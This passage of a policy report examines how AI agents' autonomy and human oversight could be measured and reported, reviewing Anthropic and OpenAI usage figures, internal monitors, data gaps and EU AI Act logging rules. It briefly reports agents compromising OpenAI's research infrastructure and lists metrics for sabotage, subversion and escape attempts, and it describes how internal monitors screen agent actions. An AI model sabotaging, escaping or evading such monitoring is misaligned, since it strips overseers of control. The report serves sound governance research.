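| Chan and colleagues (2024) | Agent activity in high-risk settings* | Not specified | Not specified | Governments and the public | Not specified |
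| Nicholas | Use in high-risk domains* | Not specified | AI companies | The public | Not specified |
| Charnock and colleagues | Time that runs go unsteered* | Seconds, minutes, hours or days | Developers | Trusted third parties or regulators; public summary at the developer's discretion | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change |
| Charnock and colleagues | Expert review of pipeline changes* | % of changes | Developers | As above | As above |
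| Charnock and colleagues | Internal inference on internally deployed models* | % of operations, GPU-hours or tokens | Developers | As above | As above |
| Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Sabotage attempts caught in tests | % of attempts | AI companies | The company itself | Not specified |
| Chan, Padarath and colleagues | AI-generated work with defects* | % of outputs, by level of review | AI companies | The company itself | Regular; interval not specified |
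| Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Subversion incidents* | Number and severity | AI companies | Governments, in confidence | Not specified |
| Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Computing's share of research spending | % of spending | AI companies | Governments, in confidence | Not specified |
| Hadfield and colleagues | How long models can run autonomously* | Not specified | AI companies | The public, or auditors and regulators | Quarterly, as an option |
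| Hadfield and colleagues | Escape attempts by agents* | Not specified | AI companies | As above | As above |

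## What AI companies already publish about their agents

AI companies already publish some of the figures requested in these proposals. Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, gives the most detailed account of ordinary use. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added figures on agents that do research inside the companies and help build later models. In most cases the company chose the measure, collected the data and rated the results itself.

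### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's February study used whole sessions from Claude Code and 998,481 separate tool calls from the public API, which thousands of customers use. The API calls are separate because Anthropic cannot join API requests into sessions. The API data covers many industries, while people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may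 have switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

Anthropic argues that better models don't fully explain the rise, because they would have produced a jump at each release and the rise was smooth. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. This is plausible, but the smooth rise is weak evidence for it. Users switch to a new model at different times, which would blur any jump, and a longer turn may just mean a harder task.

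The company also reports that, when its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged how difficult each task was and whether it succeeded. The success rate covers only the hardest of four categories, but the intervention figure appears to cover all sessions, so it isn't clear that people intervened less on the hardest tasks.

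The most useful finding for anyone designing a reporting rule is that experienced users give Claude Code more autonomy but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

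A regulator who saw only the interruption rate might therefore conclude that experienced users give the agent less freedom, when by the other measure they give it more. The overall rate also depends on the mix of new and experienced users. Suppose half of all turns come from new users, who interrupt 5% of them, and half from experienced users, who interrupt 9%. The overall rate is 7%. If new sign-ups raise the new users' share of turns to 80%, the rate falls to 5.8%, even though neither group has changed how it supervises the agent.

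Whether experience itself changes how people supervise is less certain. The data on experience covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the shift could just be people changing that setting.

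The interruption rate is also hard to interpret because an interruption does not always mean the agent made a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

Claude Code also pauses to ask for clarification, and does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35%, is to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic counts these pauses as a form of oversight, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. A reporting scheme that counted only human interruptions would leave out these pauses.

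### A million tool calls

For the API data, Anthropic had Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Most calls were low-risk. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy.

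According to Anthropic, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. In a sample of about one million calls, that still means about 200,000 had no visible safeguard and about 8,000 looked irreversible. Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many.

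The 73% is probably too high, since manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. A footnote gives 80%, rather than 73%, as the upper bound on calls with direct human oversight. This may be a mistake, or the two figures may use different definitions. A regulator would want to find out which before comparing Anthropic's figure with another company's.

Averaging can hide dangerous actions. If nine calls in a group score 2 for risk and one scores 10, the average is 2.8. Anthropic also leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, partly to protect privacy, so unusual uses that only a few customers have tried won't appear. Some of the riskiest groups may not be real activity. The highest-risk example in the study, hiding code that steals access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, but Anthropic believes many such cases were security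 tests. It also cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place.

Anthropic advises governments against prescribing particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action, because such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It recommends that governments focus instead on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene.

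The data gives this advice some support, because experienced users seem to replace approvals with monitoring. But the study doesn't compare how many harmful actions each approach catches, and Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers can use it with less friction. Anthropic objects to rules about how people supervise agents, but that objection doesn't extend to a duty to report how they do so. A regulator that followed the advice would need more data, since it is easier to check whether someone clicked "approve" than whether they could have intervened.

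### Later figures on delegation

In June 2026, Anthropic followed the February study with an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people. Anthropic examined who makes the decisions in a session, and did not update the figures on run length and auto-approval. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

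This measure is closer to the idea of autonomy than clock time is, because a faster computer doesn't change who chose the plan. It also correlated with the amount of work the agent did. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Users whom Claude rated as experts at the task also set off more actions per prompt, typically 12, compared with five for novices. A long chain of actions may therefore reflect a precise instruction from someone who knows the subject rather than neglect. The main weakness of the June analysis is that it excludes non-interactive use, in which no person is exchanging messages with the agent. Anthropic says that this is a substantial share of activity. A lack of supervision would matter most in these runs.

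The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, is the company's longest-running measure. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that in the first edition, from February 2025, Claude worked with the person in 57% of uses ("augmentation") and performed the task directly in 43% ("automation"). In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that augmentation had risen to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, so it had fallen below that level in the meantime. Automated use still dominated API traffic. Anthropic (2026) then found a slight further rise in augmentation on both Claude.ai and the API, using a week of data from February 2026.

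These shares don't measure supervision directly. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and takes the result, but also if there is a feedback loop, such as when the user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. A conversation in which the user sends back a draft five times could therefore count as automated, though an intervention rate might include all five corrections.

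The June edition also rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only conversations served by its Sonnet models. This is a good reason to report autonomy by product, since a single figure for a model would average over very different ways of using it.

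Figures from other companies' products are less informative about oversight. Anthropic cites a 2025 study of usage data from Perplexity, an AI search company, in which Yang and colleagues found that productivity and learning tasks dominated. This helps show what people want from agents, but not how closely they watch them.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, GitHub was processing 275 million commits (saved changes to code) a week by mid-2026. Claude Code made 2.6 million a week, or 4.5% of all *public* commits. That would be under 1% of the 275 million, so Claude Code's share looks about five times as large when only public commits are counted. Neither percentage shows whether a person read the code before it was committed.

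### Agents that do AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how far agents had taken over the companies' own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, had argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which uses the AL0 to AL5 scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" this work. AL5 has no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's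 AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the measured work had reached AL5.

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so AL3 alone accounted for over 64%. If staff begin giving slightly broader instructions across many tasks, much of the work can move from AL3 ("close direction") to AL4 ("supervision") at once, and the index will jump even though each task changes only slightly. The rise from under 1% to 26% probably reflects a real change, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as independent.

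Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges two problems, the lack of a standard method and the use of AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

Surveying staff instead has its own difficulties. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in a risk report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

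The September release also described how Anthropic monitors its research and engineering agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions, of which the monitor blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A block rate by itself doesn't show how many of the blocked decisions would have caused harm, or how many harmful ones the monitor allowed.

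A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. BusinessToday reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per 1,000. If both figures describe the same step, the system covers 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and sends about one in every one to two million to people. This is one of the more informative disclosures by any AI company because it shows how much of the oversight is automated.

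OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) eleven days before Anthropic's index, and claimed at the same time that it now had an "automated research intern". The paper reports something closer to an intervention rate. OpenAI used an agentic classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

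The rate counts a task with one intervention the same as a task with ten. The headline figure covers only successful tasks, so it omits those that failed despite someone's attempts to help. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may remove some of the research that is hardest to check.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both compared the hours worked by agents and people. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. With an eight-hour workday, that is nearly 25 agent-hours per person, or roughly one agent running around the clock. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

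OpenAI's ratio covers its research organisation, while Anthropic's covers the whole company but only the agents that employees direct interactively, so the two ratios don't show that Anthropic relies on agents twice as heavily. Waiting time could affect the comparison even more. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If a company counted that time as work, six agent-hours would contain about 1.2 hours of activity.

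However, agent hours do show a limit on oversight. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees build tools to keep track of the agents. BusinessToday reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A low intervention rate in such a company could simply mean that people have too much to read.

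| Company figure | What it covers | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of AI research led by Claude (Anthropic) | Work at AL4 in August 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Six agent-hours per employee hour (Wilmers and colleagues) | Interactive agents across the company in August 2026 | Anthropic's count of hours |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | The research organisation in mid-August 2026 | OpenAI's count of agent runtime |
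| Over half of tasks needed an intervention (OpenAI) | Successful tasks of four to eight human hours, over six months | OpenAI's classifier |

### How typical these disclosures are

Two outside scorecards suggest that most companies disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scores model developers out of 100 on what they disclose, with new indicators on usage data and monitoring. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the new indicators and from newly scored companies, so it doesn't prove that each developer became more secretive. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The subjects on which companies were most opaque included training data, computing power, and the use and impact of models after release.

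*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), examines 30 agent products using public information and correspondence with developers. It finds that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23. These findings concern safety documents rather than usage figures, but a developer that doesn't publish its test results, which safety researchers have requested for years, seems unlikely to volunteer its intervention rates.

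### What companies leave out

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly describes the available evidence on research automation as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Some gaps come from secrecy, but many come from the lack of a schedule or a fixed method.

Anthropic said in February that it planned to extend its analysis of agents over time, but its June follow-up used different measures and doesn't show whether the longest Claude Code runs kept getting shorter after January. The Economic Index has appeared more often, but at irregular intervals, and in mid-November 2026 Anthropic's dashboard for it still listed June 26 as its last update. The company plans to publish the R&D Automation Index regularly, which would be an improvement if it keeps the interval and method consistent.

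A schedule matters because a company that can choose when to publish can wait for a good result. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done this in February. Its chart showed run length rising until early January and then falling, and the company tried to explain the fall. Under a quarterly rule, readers wouldn't have to rely on a company choosing to publish unfavourable results.

Definitions have changed even faster than publication dates. In 2026 alone, Anthropic described its agents' independence by turn length, interventions per session, the share of decisions made by Claude, a five-point autonomy rating, the share of research at AL4, and agent-hours. Six different measures can't show a trend, though each has its merits and it would have been unwise to settle permanently on turn length. The June edition of the Economic Index also replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and introduced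 a new classifier. Companies could largely solve this problem by publishing the old measure alongside the new one for a few periods, so that readers can see how much of a change comes from the method.

OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says they cover most, but not all, of its agents' use. Even so, it believes that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Presumably, then, OpenAI doesn't think imperfect definitions are a reason to wait.

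Voluntary reports do contain some bad news. In the same document, OpenAI disclosed that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and that it had temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also published an awkward finding that it could easily have left out. After it tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to training experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. This is useful evidence for anyone who hopes to slow AI development by restricting one model.

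Companies are more guarded about information that might help competitors. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to the assessment, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could accelerate other developers.

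This concern is legitimate, but it is stronger for research methods than for a count of interruptions. The terms of the assessment also offer a model for public statistics, because METR had the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that they haven't seen some important evidence. When a company leaves a figure out of its own blog post, readers usually can't tell that the figure was ever calculated.

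The hardest gap to fill is data about agents at companies that publish nothing. Customers have little reason to suspect a company that doesn't report its intervention rate, because they don't know whether a high rate is good or bad. The pressure to publish is therefore weaker than in markets where buyers assume that a seller with good results would advertise them. The companies that do publish may also differ from the rest, for instance by having better monitoring systems or more staff who study the data. This makes figures from Anthropic and OpenAI a poor basis for estimating how much supervision agents receive elsewhere.

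## Agent activity that company reports cannot see

Even if every AI company published as much as Anthropic and OpenAI do, their reports would leave out a good deal of agent activity, because some of it never reaches their servers and some arrives in pieces they can't reliably put back together.

### Separate requests from one agent

A language model usually keeps no memory between API requests, so the scaffold resends the instructions and history for each new action. A job with 60 tool calls therefore reaches the provider as about 60 requests, each repeating much of the previous one.

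This repetition seems to offer an easy way to link the requests. Providers already recognise repeated openings so that they can store the processed text and reuse it. By April 2026, reused text made up roughly two-fifths to half of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*).

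But matching by history can fail in ordinary cases. A scaffold may replace a long history with a summary, which makes one run look like two. Subagents may start with their own histories, and a company that launches 1,000 agents from one template produces 1,000 runs that begin identically. Anthropic considers the problem unsolved even though it can see the history attached to each tool call.

Mistakes in joining requests into runs would distort the statistics. If a provider splits a 40-minute run with one interruption into two 20-minute runs, the average run length halves and the share of runs interrupted falls from 100% to 50%. The simplest fix would be for the scaffold to attach the same random number to every request in a run, but customers would have to build this into their software and agree on when a new run begins.

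Routing services have a similar problem. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenRouter data that has one record per user, model and day. Two agents that a person runs on the same model on the same day share a record, and an agent that works past midnight has two.

### Review outside the transcript

Suppose a travel company's agent calls a tool to refund a customer $900. The scaffold holds the call until an employee approves it, then sends the model confirmation that the refund went through. The model provider receives the same data it would have received if no one had reviewed the refund.

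The opposite mistake, counting human involvement where there is none, is also possible. If a company uses an agent to moderate customers' messages, the transcripts contain a lot of human writing, but no human is directing the agent. Anthropic gives this as an example of why human involvement is hard to classify. Such mistakes inflate its estimate of human involvement, but the estimate also misses approvals given outside the transcripts, so the true share could still be higher.

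Control over an agent is often split between companies. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Thirteen were enterprise platforms, which typically let customers assemble their own agents. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google might supply the model for such an agent, while another company supplies the platform and the customer configures the agent. The three model companies could count most of these agents' tool calls, but a regulator would have to ask the platform company or the customer to learn who approves them. The index can't supply this information, because it describes the most capable version a customer could readily set up, which may not be the version most customers use.

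An agent may also use several companies' models. If one model plans a job and another company's model writes the code, each provider sees part of the run, and adding up their reports counts the run twice. Borri and colleagues found that 70% of OpenRouter accounts had used at least two providers. This figure overstates how often a single agent uses several providers, since a person may use different models for different projects. In the latest month of their data, 35.8% of applications used two or more models, but some of those may have switched models during the month or used two from the same company.

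### Open-weight models, hosted and private

The developer of an open-weight model may receive no data on its use. A cloud company that hosts the model receives the requests, but a firm that runs it on its own machines can keep all the records inside the firm. Most figures on open-weight use cover only hosted models.

Open-weight models' share of tokens differed widely between two routing services in April 2026. On OpenRouter, they accounted for nearly half of tokens in one week of that month. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports 11% for the month on AI Gateway, the web company's routing service. The share on AI Gateway rose to 36% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

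| Service and period | Share of tokens | Share of requests | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, week of April 13, 2026 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 15.3% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Not given | Under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Not given | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | Not given | 8.6% |

Neither service is representative of the whole market. Vercel's shares are conservative because they count only four developers that serve their own open-weight models. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens and, according to Borri and colleagues, probably has an unusually high share of developers and sophisticated users. The 2% figure is rough because the estimate of the world total is based on major providers' volumes, which exclude private hardware.

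Open-weight models have continued to gain share on OpenRouter. Citing data collected by Mozilla, Business Standard (2026) reports that the five most-used models there in June, measured by tokens, were all open-weight, although open models did not lead by number of requests. The investor Tunguz puts the open-weight share at 69.1% of tokens from the models his count could identify.

These shares cover chatbots as well as agents, but agents now account for most of OpenRouter's tokens. In September 2026, 76.8% of tokens were in responses that ended in a tool call, up from 8.5% a year earlier, according to Borri and colleagues' labour market paper. Token counts overstate the number of agent actions, however, because agents send long histories. In a sample from June to October, agent and coding tasks used about two thirds of tokens. The average agent request used 48,282 tokens and the average coding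 request 61,007, compared with 9,477 for other tasks, which implies that agent and coding tasks made up only about a quarter of requests.

Open-weight models also seem good enough for demanding agent work. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that puts their performance gap with closed models at 3% by some measures, on certain tasks including coding. A general comparison would be less favourable, but open-weight models are also being used more like closed ones. Vercel reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model built for long agent jobs, was handling requests as large as those sent to Claude Opus 4.8 within about two weeks of its July release.

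Private use is much harder to measure. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article from Mozilla.ai, criticises a report that used OpenRouter data to show small models losing share. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters can run on a laptop with free software such as Ollama, so people may be running them at home or at work instead of through OpenRouter. Mozilla.ai has an interest in this argument because it sells products for monitoring such use, but the argument is correct. Download counts don't measure use either, since a firm can download a model once and run thousands of agents on it, or never use it.

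Surveys can reach people whose models send no usage data to the company that made them. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla found that 79% of developers adding AI functions to their applications used open models. Of those using open models, 51% ran them in production, or about 40% of the whole group. Some would have used hosted versions, and the survey counts developers rather than agent runs. It is good evidence that open-weight use is common, but it can't reliably show how much agent activity is missing from company reports.

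### Agents observed through their tools

Studies of the tools agents use can detect agents regardless of which model they run on. Stein measured usage by downloads and found that tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Such studies can also detect new uses of agents before AI companies build them into their own products. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

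Estimates of software's share of agent activity depend heavily on the data source, however. Software accounts for 90% of tool downloads in Stein's data, 58% of tokens in an OpenRouter study that he cites, and nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API. These figures use different units and cover different sets of users, so they cannot be used to check one another. Stein had download data for only about a quarter of the tools he catalogued, and public catalogues miss tools that a company writes for itself.

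Another approach is to read an agent's code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, scores an agent's autonomy from its scaffold's code, without giving the agent a task. This could show that a scaffold requires a person to approve every payment, but not whether that person reads each one before approving it.

Finished work also provides evidence of agent activity. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. This indicates how widely people use agents, but not how long the agents worked or who supervised them.

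### How much missing data matters

Suppose that company reports cover 70% of all turns, and that users interrupted 9% of the turns covered. Those interruptions make up 0.70 × 9% = 6.3% of all turns. If users never interrupted the remaining turns, the true rate is 6.3%. If they interrupted every one, it is 6.3% + 30% = 36.3%. With coverage *c* and reported rate *r*, the limits are:

$$cr \;\le\; \text{true rate} \;\le\; cr + (1-c)$$

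The range is always as wide as the share of unreported turns. If the reported rate drops to 6% in the next quarter and coverage stays the same, the true rate lies between 4.2% and 34.2%, so interruptions across all agents might have become more common.

The reports can't supply the 70% either, because each company knows only its own turns. If only developers of closed models reported, usage elsewhere matched OpenRouter's in April, and requests were a fair substitute for turns, the reports would cover 54.8% of turns. A reported rate of 9% would then mean a true rate between 4.9% and 50.1%. A regulator that measured coverage by spending would get 84.7% and think the uncovered share was about a third of its actual size.

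The problem is worse for run length and action volume because they have no natural maximum. If companies report 700 million tool calls, the total is at least that, but the reports put no upper limit on it.

Even a rough estimate for the unreported turns greatly narrows the range of possible interruption rates. If a survey showed that users interrupt between 5% and 15% of those turns, the range in the first example would shrink from 30 percentage points to three, running from 7.8% to 10.8%.

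### Who could fill the gaps

Surveys could supply that information if they collected logs instead of relying on memory. People can probably say whether they run an agent on their own computer, but few could say how often they interrupted it last month. Mozilla.ai's article describes software that sends usage events from locally run models to a central dashboard, so a statistics agency could ask a random sample of firms to install something similar. A serious weakness is that the firms that refused might be the ones that supervise their agents least. The results would still be better than assuming that private agents resemble Claude Code.

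Deployers could report approvals that model providers never see, with a size threshold to exempt small businesses. Suppose 10,000 firms run agents and the largest 200 account for 80% of turns. A threshold covering only those 200 would exempt 98% of firms and leave an uncertainty of 20 percentage points, which a sample of the smaller firms could narrow. Deployers' reports would still miss agents that staff run without permission. Employers can look for these agents while they are running. *Detecting Shadow AI* explains that a running agent often appears on a computer as a group of linked programs, including its tool servers and the browsers they control.

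Routing services and companies that host models are probably the best first sources of data on open-weight use. OpenRouter already records whether each response ends in a tool call, regardless of who made the model. Its reports would overlap with developers' reports, because a request to Claude through OpenRouter also reaches Anthropic. Each service would therefore have to state how many requests it passed to each provider. A cloud company that only rents out machines knows much less about what runs on them, but Chan and colleagues think computing providers could be important partners in overseeing large deployments that no deployer runs.

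Tool providers can count actions that matter, such as payments, even if the agent uses a private model. But one run may use ten services, so the sum of their counts measures actions rather than runs. Providers also need to know which requests come from agents, and Staufer and colleagues found that most agents in their index do not identify themselves as AI to third parties by default. The Model Context Protocol, the standard behind the tools that Stein counted, initially had no way to verify who was connecting, though *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes later work to add one. Agent identifiers would make the counts more complete and could link a run across several companies' models. An agent on private hardware could still omit its identifier unless services refused requests without one.

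### Whether reporting would drive users away

A common objection is that reporting duties on visible providers will push users towards unreported ones, leaving regulators with less information. Switching is easy. Vercel says that changing models on its service takes one line of code. Three in four teams with substantial use in both June and July 2026 moved at least a tenth of their use to different models.

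The same data suggests that few customers would leave a developer over a modest reporting cost, such as the cost of publishing its intervention rate. In July, Anthropic received 65% of spending on Vercel's service even though its tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers.

US export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June, days after its release. When it became available again in July, its daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Some of the original users may have found substitutes, though the model had been available so briefly that it had few regular users.

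The objection is stronger for identifiers that could lead back to a person, and for people with something to hide. Even a few such users could matter if they ran the riskiest agents. If the reporting duty covered hosts and routing services as well as developers, users could no longer avoid being counted by moving to a hosted open-weight model, which is the easiest way to do so now. Extending the duty to developers of open-weight models, which one US federal bill covers, would achieve less, because a developer that receives no usage records has none to report.

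## Logging and reporting duties on businesses that deploy agents

A business that operates an agent can often see approvals and refusals that never reach the model provider, so its records are a natural source of autonomy statistics. The EU's AI Act will require some of these businesses to keep logs, but not to publish anything computed from them. A New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would require businesses to report on their use of AI without requiring them to keep logs.

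### The EU AI Act's chain of records

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, and several of its articles deal with records of how those systems behave in use. Article 12 requires the systems to be designed so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and supervise its operation.

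Article 19 requires the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. A recruitment firm that runs an agent on its own servers will probably have to keep the logs, but it may have none to keep if a vendor hosts the agent.

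Article 72 comes closest to requiring statistics. Under it, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, including data that deployers supply. The provider of a recruitment agent might track how often recruiters overrule its rankings and investigate if the rate changes. But the article doesn't prescribe any such measure, and the analysis is meant to check that the system still complies with the Act.

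Authorities can demand logs from a provider through a reasoned request under Article 21. None of these articles requires a company to publish totals or to send them to an authority routinely, so a company could comply without the public learning how long its agents run.

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. For other high-risk systems, it states only what the logs are for. Logs for remote biometric identification must include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results, which is close to recording run length and human involvement. Extending these two requirements to all high-risk agents would be a modest change and would make the logs much more useful for statistics.

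### Which agents are high-risk, and from when

The Act has no legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's legal treatment depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

| Type of agent | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Recruitment agent that screens and ranks applicants | Yes |
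| Finance agent that processes invoices and payments | Only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Customer service agent that answers queries and gives refunds | Only if it is part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software | Not for that work alone |

The best public data on autonomy covers coding agents, most of which fall outside these logging duties. Being able to delete a company's live database does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk.

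The duties on high-risk systems are also not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first full calendar year of mandatory logs from recruitment agents will therefore be 2028.

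Technical standards could supply the missing detail before then. Nannini and colleagues describe two relevant drafts: prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging. The European standards bodies aimed to finish their AI Act standards by the end of 2026. Early that year, prEN 18229-1 was still confidential, and the EU's AI Office had not published guidance specifically about agents.

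Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This gives providers a reason of their own to compute statistics from logs. For example, if recruiters overruled an agent in 4% of cases in spring and 12% in autumn, the agent may have changed, but so may the applicants or the recruiters.

### What a usable log record contains

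To compute autonomy statistics, an analyst needs to know when each action happened, which agent took it, which tool the agent used, whether a person approved it and how it turned out. Each record also needs a run identifier so the analyst can group actions from the same run.

*Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record format for coding agents and compares it with two existing sources. One is the gateway, a proxy that passes requests to a model. The other is the transcript, a log that the agent saves on the programmer's computer.

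| Information needed | Closest field in the proposed format | Availability in existing logs |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time of each request | In both sources |
| Agent | Name of the agent product | In transcripts; only partly recoverable from the gateway |
| Run | Session identifier | In transcripts, but not at the gateway |
| Tool | Stage and type of action (optional) | No standard equivalent |
| Approval | None | Not assessed |
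| Outcome | Link to the finished work, and a type such as "abandoned" | In neither source |

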